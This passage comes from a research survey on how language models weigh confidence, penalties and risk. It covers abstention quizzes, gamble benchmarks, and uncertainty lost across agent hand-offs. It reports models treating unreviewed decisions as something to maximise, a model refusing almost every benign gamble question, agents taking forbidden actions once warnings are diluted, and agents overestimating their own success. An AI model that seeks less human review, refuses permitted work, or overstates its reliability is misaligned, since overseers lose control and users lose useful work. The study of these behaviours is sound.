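This is close to a clean case of ignoring the stakes, since the models only had to compare two numbers in the prompt to decide correctly. The exception is that two of the model families weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability they were given. When Moon removed the question and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, which is still a weak response. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question included, at 0.46 and 0.31.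 On ordinary questions, though, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Moon's results cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The strongest models may do better, as GPT-5.5 did in Sun and colleagues' tests when it could reason first. Moon also reports a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question. According to Moon, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) likewise found that frontier models refused more often as penalties grew, but did not refuse in the way that would have earned the most points.

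### Evidence that models do use their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a thousand factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its choice. In the second round, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain.

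GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round was the best predictor of which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The other three models showed the same general pattern.

Something else might drive both confidence and abstention, producing this correlation. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the internal activity of Gemma, the only model where they could do so. They took the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Gemma abstained 28% of the time without intervention, 66.5% when they pushed its confidence down as far as they tried, and 7% when they pushed it up.

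This is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence causes abstention in Gemma, though it may not be confidence alone. The researchers selected the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the signal they added could include a direct push towards or away from abstaining. In their statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence account for about two-thirds of the effect, and a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence accounts for a quarter.

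In a final round, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it had no reason to abstain at that threshold.

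### How both findings can hold

Most of the conflict disappears when confidence and cost are considered separately. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%. Its confidence predicts its decisions, and changing its confidence changes them. But if the model keeps this cutoff when the penalty for an error rises from 1 to 100, its abstention rate will not change. Kumaran and colleagues would correctly find that such a model uses its confidence, and Wang and colleagues would correctly find that it ignores the penalty.

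The round with stated thresholds is harder to reconcile because the cutoff did move in that round. One likely reason is that Kumaran and colleagues spelled out the procedure. They instructed the model to estimate its confidence, compare it with the threshold, and then output either an answer or the number 5, which meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help. Wang and colleagues stated only a penalty, so their models had to work out the required confidence themselves. Moon did state the threshold, but used much smaller models.

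Kumaran and colleagues also adapted their tests to get enough abstention to study. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write twenty paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most when the threshold was 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. These choices are sensible for testing whether a mechanism exists, but they mean the results describe models under prompts that worked on them. An operator who writes one reasonable prompt may not get the same behaviour.

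Other work on prompts fits this account. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, told them the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and added guidance about truthfulness and humility. Together, these changes reduced the share of false answers when the models chose to answer. According to Moon, however, the models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

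### Applying the rule from outside

If a model states its confidence but doesn't act on it, an ordinary program can act on it instead. Wang and colleagues replaced a model's answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table gives some of their results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. They divided the scores by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate the average. A model that declined every question would score 0.

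| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Humanity's Last Exam: external rule | GPQA Diamond: own decisions | GPQA Diamond: external rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | +0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | +0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | +0.002 |

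The external rule removed more than four-fifths of GPT-5-mini's loss on Humanity's Last Exam without any change to the model. But even with the rule, all ten models would have done better on that exam by declining every question. The rule relies on the model's stated confidence, and GPT-5-mini's was off by an average of 58 percentage points there, compared with 9 on the science questions. The rule corrects the models' failure to account for the penalty, but not their severe overconfidence on the hardest questions.

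Another weakness of stated confidence as an input is that it can predict whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before they knew that they could abstain. The models later saw their answers again and chose either to commit to them, which meant a fictitious user would see the answer, or to say "I don't know". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ratings separated committed answers from withheld ones better than they separated correct answers from wrong ones, by 0.16 on average.

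A gap like this can arise even when nothing is wrong. If a model always withholds answers that it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly even if they barely predict which answers are correct. Kumaran therefore took four models that answer without reasoning first and removed the part of their ratings that could be explained by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. The remainder still predicted which answers the models would withhold, with a median of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting which were correct.

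A program that applies a threshold to stated confidence may therefore be relying partly on the model's own judgement about whether to stand by its answer, which the threshold was supposed to replace. In the four models that didn't reason first, the probabilities of the answer options predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. But many commercial models don't reveal those probabilities, and in the reasoning models that Kumaran could check, they were no more reliable than the stated ratings.

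Moon tried an external threshold with a different signal, the probability that a model gave to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. Moon used questions with known answers to convert this probability into a realistic chance of being right. At t = 0.5 the method clearly beat the "I abstain" line, because it answered 46% of the questions instead of 7% and was right on 71% of them. At 0.75 there was no clear difference.

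The conversion also worked badly on unfamiliar material. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the program answered too many questions. At t = 0.75 it scored lower than if it had declined them all. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. A network operator would face the same risk if traffic changed after the threshold was fitted.

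### Newer models and unequal costs

Most of these results come from small or older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Wang and colleagues mostly tested the cheaper versions of commercial models. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison of twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

Lei and colleagues' benchmark has 15,000 questions. A model should answer half of them and refuse the rest, for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. Each question has its own penalty for a wrong answer. To set these penalties, the researchers showed language models four questions at a time and had them pick the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order agreed fairly well with human judgements (rank correlation 0.71).

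Refusing a question that has an answer also costs something here, because the user has to look for help elsewhere. If an error costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs C, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − C)/(1 + L).

Lei and colleagues set C, the penalty for refusing to answer, at 2 points. When a wrong answer loses 10 points, this lowers the confidence a model needs before it should answer from 91% to 73%. At 80% confidence, answering loses 1.2 points on average and refusing loses 2, so the model should answer, although it should refuse if there were no penalty for refusing.

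GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest share of any model. But it correctly refused only 62% of the questions that called for refusal, and it scored 0.730 out of 1 overall, slightly below the older GPT-5's 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly, but it got the highest overall score, 0.823, because it correctly refused 92% of the others. Sol did better in subjects where mistakes were minor and lost more where they were serious.

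All twenty models in this comparison answered without extended reasoning. When Lei and colleagues turned extended reasoning on for four of them, those models solved more problems but refused fewer of the questions they should have refused. The overall score rose from 0.699 to 0.732 for GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5, and hardly changed for the other two.

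Lei and colleagues also compared a simple hint about refusing with an instruction to assess the risk of each question before answering.

| Model | No extra prompt | Hint about refusing | Instruction to assess the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

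The hint helped three of the four models more than asking them to think about consequences did. For two of those three, the instruction about risk made little difference. This resembles Moon's finding that offering a way out matters more than stating the stakes.

*UtilityBench* doesn't settle whether newer models are sensitive to stakes, however. The models were not given the penalties, so they had to estimate how harmful each mistake would be. No question appeared twice with different penalties, so a low score could come from misjudging the harm, failing to detect that a question had no answer, or not accounting for the harm at all. Separating these explanations would require running the quiz with stated penalties on current models.

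### A quiz is not a network

Running a system differs from answering quiz questions in ways that could make the model's task easier or harder. The uncertainty in a quiz is mostly epistemic, since the answer is fixed and the model may not know it. The crane agent's uncertainty comes mainly from the radio channel, and its digital twin can report how often the delay exceeds the limit. The agent can use that figure without judging its own knowledge. This should make its task easier than the quiz, although Moon's small models made poor use of a probability even when the prompt supplied it.

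Abstaining in a network also differs from leaving an answer blank, because the base station always has some split of its bandwidth, and an agent that declines a new split keeps the old one in force. If the old split is already making the crane's commands late, declining could do more harm than accepting a risky proposal. In the formula from Lei and colleagues, the required confidence falls below zero once C is larger than L, so the agent should act even if it will probably be wrong. A model that had learned to abstain whenever the prompt offered the option would do harm in that situation.

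A network agent has other options besides accepting and refusing. It can ask for two more megahertz, or pass the decision to an engineer while keeping a temporary reserve. Here, being careful mostly means choosing a larger margin when late commands would do more harm. These quizzes don't measure that, because they only let a model answer or abstain. A model that abstains at the same rate for every penalty might still leave more spare bandwidth for a crane than for a video.

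## How do language models choose between gambles?

A choice between a gamble and a sure payment can show how much caution a model applies, which a quiz can't. The researcher can also state the odds, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge. Economists have long used such choices to measure people's attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave choices of this kind to nine current models.

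### What a gamble is worth to a model

In the researchers' basic test, the model chooses between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 10 tokens. The sure payment is between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers offer each sure amount 50 times and look for the amount at which the model picks the gamble half the time. That amount is the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it treats as worth the same as the gamble.

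Suppose a model is offered a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens. It gambles when the alternative is a sure payment of 7 tokens, takes the sure payment when it is 9, and chooses each option equally often when it is 8. Its certainty equivalent is then 8 tokens, and its risk premium is the 2-token difference from the expected value, or 20% of that value. A risk-neutral model has a risk premium of zero, and a risk-seeking model has a certainty equivalent above 10 tokens.

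In practice, a risk-neutral model usually scores 9.5 on this test. It chooses the gamble over a sure payment of 9 tokens, but at 10 tokens the two options are worth the same. If it then takes the sure payment, its estimated switching point is halfway between 9 and 10.

The method doesn't show why a model gives up expected value. The model may be risk-averse, or it may treat the second ten tokens as less useful than the first ten, and either would lower the certainty equivalent.

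### Newer models mostly follow the expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the test on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, to see how attitudes to risk have changed. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed less regularly among the smaller versions, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of risk neutrality. The newer models' choices also depended less on details such as the order of the options.

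The researchers suspect that both trends have the same cause. A model that calculates each option's expected value and picks the larger will be risk-neutral and give the same answer however the question is worded. The early models were closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

The older models could usually calculate the expected value, though, but they more often chose according to the details of the scenario instead. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, including on realistic scenarios about crops, transport and medicine. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies where they chose against it, and they rarely got it wrong. The context changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 of the benchmark's tests and GPT-5.6's in only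 one, about an investment portfolio. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario was 35% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5.6.

Not every family moved this way. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are more cautious than their predecessors when they see only the numbers.

### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a pension fund for teachers and chose between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. It noted that the gamble had the higher expected return, but argued that the fund should maximise its chance of meeting its obligations to retirees. The crane agent needed to reason this way, because its service also loses most of its value when it falls short of what was promised.

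In another scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45, and wrote that oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated the number of unreviewed decisions as something to maximise. When the sure option was 34, they calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model's written reasons may not be the real cause of its choice.

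The data in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* contradict its description of Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models". The figures measure how much the certainty equivalent varies, so a higher number means less stability.

| Model | Standard deviation over repeated runs | Shift when the options change order | Shift when sure amounts appear together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
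| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

All figures are in tokens, for a gamble worth 10. Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four, and the sentence in the text is probably a mistake. This reading also fits the researchers' explanation, since the choices of a model that weighs several considerations can vary more than those of one that compares two numbers.

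Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. It refused every time when choosing tokens for itself and 69% of the time when choosing them for a person. These refusals are weak evidence of extreme risk aversion, which is how Mikaelson and colleagues describe them, because a model that disliked the risk would take the sure option available in every question. The refusal rate also varied with the order of the options. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, it was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, and the researchers themselves suspect that the wording triggered them.

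### Larger sums bring more caution

A separate experiment raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest gamble paid $5 million or $15 million.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
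| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | under 4% | under 4% |

A model with a premium of 15% accepts a sure $8.5 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. These models accepted less even though the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral with tokens, but even it did not always follow the expected value.

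These frontier models adjust to the stakes more than most models did in the quizzes, where abstention barely changed as penalties rose. The gambling task is easier because the prompt states the odds. The researchers don't know why the models respond to the stakes. The models may have picked up human habits from their training data, or later training may have taught them to be careful with serious decisions. The experiment doesn't test fear of disaster, though, because even the worst outcome at the highest stakes is a gain of $5 million.

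Some models also became more cautious when the tokens belonged to a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a human, and Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no meaningful difference. An operator who switches models might therefore get a different level of caution from the same prompt.

In Rong, Huang and colleagues' *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), six frontier models played poker against copies of themselves. The researchers raised the big blind, a forced bet, from 10 chips to 200 but kept each player's starting stack at 1,000. Five of the models entered fewer hands as the blind rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already the most selective, hardly changed. GPT-5.4 played the most hands at the lowest blind, about 45%, and responded mainly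 by raising less often. It is hard to say whether this is prudent, because players who keep folding still lose chips to forced bets, and lose them faster when the blind is high.

### Choosing without time to reason

Models that have to answer at once behave differently. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) described investments by their expected return and standard deviation and had twelve models choose with a single token of output. All twelve were risk-averse, which shows that models can respond to the spread of outcomes without reasoning, at least when the prompt gives it as a number. But how much a model valued an option could change if the option moved to a different place in the list, or if the list included another option that no sensible investor would pick.

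Barkan and colleagues also found that every model they tested was risk averse, based on which programming contracts it accepted. Most were less risk averse once losses had passed $2.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of twenty language models, some reasoning and some conversational, and 360 people. Each chose between gambles in three pairs, framed both as gains and as losses. In one pair, the options were an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500. The frontier reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff, while the correlation for the frontier conversational models was below 0.5. The order of the options and the wording of the request strongly affected the conversational models' choices.

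Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model with that training, behaved like the reasoning group, while the ordinary conversational version of the same size did not. Asking for a mathematical explanation was a poor substitute for the training, since most models came closer to the expected-payoff rule when they gave a one-sentence reason instead.

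### When the odds have to be inferred

The "DH" in the title stands for description and history. Ge and colleagues stated the odds in half of the comparison. In the other half, they showed the models 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left them to work out the odds. Every frontier model moved away from the expected-payoff rule when it saw a history, with a modest change for the reasoning models and a large one for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, also changed sharply. Many models did better with 100 past payoffs than with 20.

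This is a problem for network agents because the crane agent's hundred simulated runs are a history of this kind. If the digital twin passes on the raw runs, a small, fast model may use them badly, even if it would have chosen well when told "late in 5% of cases".

To see how the models weighed probabilities, Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula to their choices. When odds were stated, the three frontier reasoning models gave small probabilities slightly too much weight, so that a 10% chance counted as roughly 14%. When given histories instead, they weighed probabilities almost exactly. The fit for GPT-4.1 suggested that it neglected small probabilities when odds were stated, but the formula described its choices poorly. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B also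 weighed stated probabilities almost exactly when it could reason first.

How often a loss occurs can matter as well as how large it is. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and learn the payoffs only by playing. Two of the decks are better in the long run. They have equal expected returns, but one has small, frequent penalties and the other has larger, less frequent ones.

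In the last ten of 80 rounds, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the deck with rarer penalties. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the deck with small, frequent penalties, while people chose the two about equally. Li and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how often penalties come. An agent that knew the average payoff of each deck would have no reason to prefer either. But a model that sticks with the deck that has paid best so far could settle on one after a lucky start, so the preference may partly reflect how the models learn. For a crane, the deck with rarer penalties resembles a split that is seldom late but very late when it fails. The models in this study are now old, and they did not all favour the same deck.

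### Does caution carry over from one task to another?

An operator might test a model on gambles to try to predict how it will run a network. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this approach. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone in hidden winds, assigned urgency levels to patients and managed investments. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with how boldly the participants acted, which distinguishes failing to see a danger from knowingly accepting it.

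Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. How sharply the models changed their behaviour as their danger ratings rose depended much more on the task than their order did. A test on investments might therefore show which of two models is more cautious, but not how much extra bandwidth either would reserve when the signal worsens.

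The drone results are weaker evidence than the others because the models rated the danger after the flight. A bumpy flight could raise the rating, so the rating may partly reflect the model's actions instead of explaining them.

### Rare disasters remain largely untested

Every gamble in the Rethink Priorities benchmark has even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that researchers should also test very unlikely, extreme outcomes, which matter most for safety.

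Even-odds gambles leave out rare, long delays like the crane's. The crane's delays average 8.5 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and 5% of them exceed the 10-millisecond limit by 8 milliseconds. An even-odds gamble with the same average and standard deviation would produce delays of 6.3 and 10.7 milliseconds, so it would break the limit half the time, but by only 0.7 milliseconds. A model's choice in one of these cases is weak evidence of what it would choose in the other.

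The lowest probability in Ge and colleagues' gambles is 10%, which is also far from a network's one in 100,000. Their data don't support applying their formula to probabilities that low. If the formula did hold there, the frontier reasoning models would treat a one-in-100,000 chance as several times more likely than it is, and so would be too careful.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies run by language models. In one example, the model running a small IT firm with no recent accidents bought 30 days of cover against a severe loss, writing that it wanted to "sleep better". This shows that a model can pay to avoid an unlikely loss, but not how often models do so or whether the price was reasonable.

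*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains a prompt that could measure uncertainty neglect. The prompt asks a model for the probability of a harmful event and then whether it would pay a premium for protection. If the loss is 1,000 and the premium is 2, even a risk-neutral buyer should buy protection when the probability is above 0.2%. A model that put the risk at 1% and still declined would be ignoring the probability it had just stated.

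Models may be more careful when they are told that the odds are unknown. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance to one with an unknown chance, but the prompt identified which was which. A digital twin with outdated traffic data would report delays without any such warning.

A prompt can also easily make the same model too cautious. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it felt mild fear, it never gambled, even when the gamble was worth far more than the sure payment.

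### Expected value and the tail

A model that calculates an expected value uses the probabilities, so it doesn't neglect uncertainty the way a model that relies on a single best guess does. It can still make a bad choice for its user, because it averages the wrong quantity or because the risk is too great for the user.

Averaging the payoffs works for money or tokens, but averaging delays led the crane agent to accept its deal. The newer models' tendency to go straight to the numbers could therefore cause uncertainty neglect in a network, even though it looks like good reasoning in a benchmark of gambles.

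The benchmark also contains evidence that a better prompt would help. In some scenarios, a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models could depart from the expected value in these cases. Rewording the prompt moved the models' certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the distance between the worst and best payoffs, compared with 15% to 24% in scenarios that stated no consequence. The comparison covers only three scenarios of each kind, but it suggests that an operator should tell the agent what happens when a command arrives late, as well as giving it the limit.

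A model can also average the right quantity and still take a risk that its user would refuse. Li and colleagues tested this with the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes. The player sees how many boxes are of each colour and bets up to 95% of the current score on one colour. Always betting the maximum on the more common colour gives the highest expected score. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to this, betting about 90% whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, and earned the highest total scores. People bet about 25% at 6 to 4 and more as the odds improved.

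Suppose a player knows the odds exactly and bets 95% of the score in each of eight rounds, with a 60% chance of winning each bet at even money. The score grows fourfold on average, but most of that average comes from the 1.7% chance of winning every round, and the player ends with less than at the start 89% of the time. With bets of 25%, the score grows by only about half on average, but the player finishes ahead 59% of the time. Someone who needs the score to survive all eight rounds would choose the smaller bets despite the lower average, but a model can't learn from the odds whether the player has that need.

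## Does uncertainty get lost over many steps and between agents?

The gambles and quizzes test one decision at a time, but a network agent usually builds on decisions that other programs have made. One program forecasts the traffic, another sets up the digital twin, and a third reads the result and accepts or rejects a split. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may treat uncertain information from another agent as fact, causing errors that spread and destabilise the whole group. The survey takes this claim from other work and doesn't test it. Experiments show that agents lose doubts and warnings when they pass work on. The evidence that this makes whole groups fail is weaker, and it comes from settings very different from a mobile network.

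### How a hand-off removes doubt

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty gets lost. Suppose a forecasting program puts a 55% chance on traffic of 200 megabits per second and a 45% chance on 320. Its output field takes only one number, so it writes 200. The next program enters 200 into the digital twin, which returns delays that are nearly all under the limit. The crane agent checks the few slow runs and accepts the split. It used all the information it received, but that information didn't include the 45% chance that the twin had simulated the wrong traffic.

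The forecasting program would have written the same 200 at 99% confidence, so a later agent can't tell a close call from a confident one. The agent might judge 200 low for the time of day, but that new estimate wouldn't show how close the forecast came to being 320. Shi and colleagues add that a tidy format makes output seem more trustworthy, because a completed form or tool call looks as if someone has checked it. They call the whole process "confidence laundering".

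Their evidence is modest. In one experiment, several models were less overconfident about an earlier agent's output when it came with a signal of uncertainty. In another, the researchers repeatedly asked Qwen-1.5B, a small model, the same questions and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. The model's internal activity predicted this variation better than its answer, a confidence score or a written description of its doubts did. Passing on text therefore loses some information about uncertainty, but this experiment doesn't show that later agents make worse decisions as a result.

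### Warnings that survive but have no effect

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed warnings through 1,296 simulated office tasks. In a typical task, a reviewing agent notices that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company but hasn't received it. A model then writes a hand-off note, and another agent decides what to do after reading the note but not the full policy. The reviewer spotted the problem in every task, so any later failure came from the note or from the agent that read it.

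| Type of hand-off | Warning weakened or lost | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original warning, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Warning placed inside an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary compressed over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

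Some of the weakened notes still mentioned the missing approval, but as a formality to complete later. Something similar happened in the log from the tutorial by Chergui and colleagues. The radio agent received two conflicting delay predictions in the hand-off but responded to only one, so the conflict did not affect its decision.

Sun and colleagues also tested fixes on 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged. Without a fix, the second agent, run in two set-ups, chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full warning cut this to zero, and telling the agent to check for authorisation cut it to 1.6%. That instruction left the note itself damaged, though, so the next agent to read it would face the same problem. In a separate test, adding only an explicit stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement cut them to 73.4%. This suggests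 that a network agent should tell the receiver what it must not do, as well as how often the delay exceeds the limit.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers told the second agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, and they designed several of the hand-offs to push it towards going ahead. A single model response simulated the "several stages" of compression. The warning was a definite rule, and a probability such as "late in 5% of cases" might survive better or worse.

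### Five steps that are each 95% reliable

Small error rates add up over a chain even when no warning gets lost. If each step is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, all the steps in a five-step task are right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Over twenty steps, this falls to 0.36. An agent that receives the result of the fifth step and treats it as 95% reliable therefore underestimates the risk of an error by a factor of more than four.

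But steps often share a cause of error, such as the same outdated traffic data. If each of five steps fails 5% of the time, the chain is right between 75% of the time, when no two steps ever fail together, and 95%, when all five always do. If a shared fault spoils all five steps 4% of the time and the rest of each step's 5% error rate is independent, the chain is right about 91% of the time.

So errors that tend to occur together make a chain more reliable than multiplication suggests, but they make a group of agents that check each other's work less reliable. Five independent checkers that each miss a mistake 5% of the time would all miss it about once in 3 million cases. With the shared fault, they would all miss it about once in 25. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents with the same base model, training or prompts can make correlated errors, so their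 agreement is weak evidence. It adds that agents in a discussion tend to move towards the apparent consensus, even when it is wrong.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how errors cluster when a model carries out tasks in a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying each step's success rate predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62% were.

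Multiplying the confidence in each step also gives a wrong result if those confidences are wrong. In a test with chains of four maths problems, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence at each step shifted the product by 0.47, while dependence between the steps shifted it by only 0.05. It therefore matters a great deal whether agents' confidence in their own work matches its reliability.

### Agents expect to succeed far more often than they do

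Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent wrote a patch, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it would work. Before the work started, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch.

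| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the patch lowered the average estimate for two of the three models, but it didn't help them tell good patches from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, estimates made before the models saw the patch separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

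Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws the agent's attention away from what makes the task hard. Before one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. A network agent that reviews a neat proposal may make the same mistake.

Asking the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, so they became more cautious but no more useful for distinguishing the two. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on the bad patches, but this too could be chance.

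The researchers also asked for estimates during the work. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). This is a problem for any plan to pass doubt along with a result, because doubt that is just as strong when the work is right doesn't help the next agent judge whether to trust it.

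Different models also made correlated errors. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the prompt asked them to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right. Kaddour and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence would compound in a larger group or whether different perspectives would correct it. The models date from late 2025, and software tasks don't directly measure how well an agent would judge a bandwidth split.

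### When counting steps beats asking the agent

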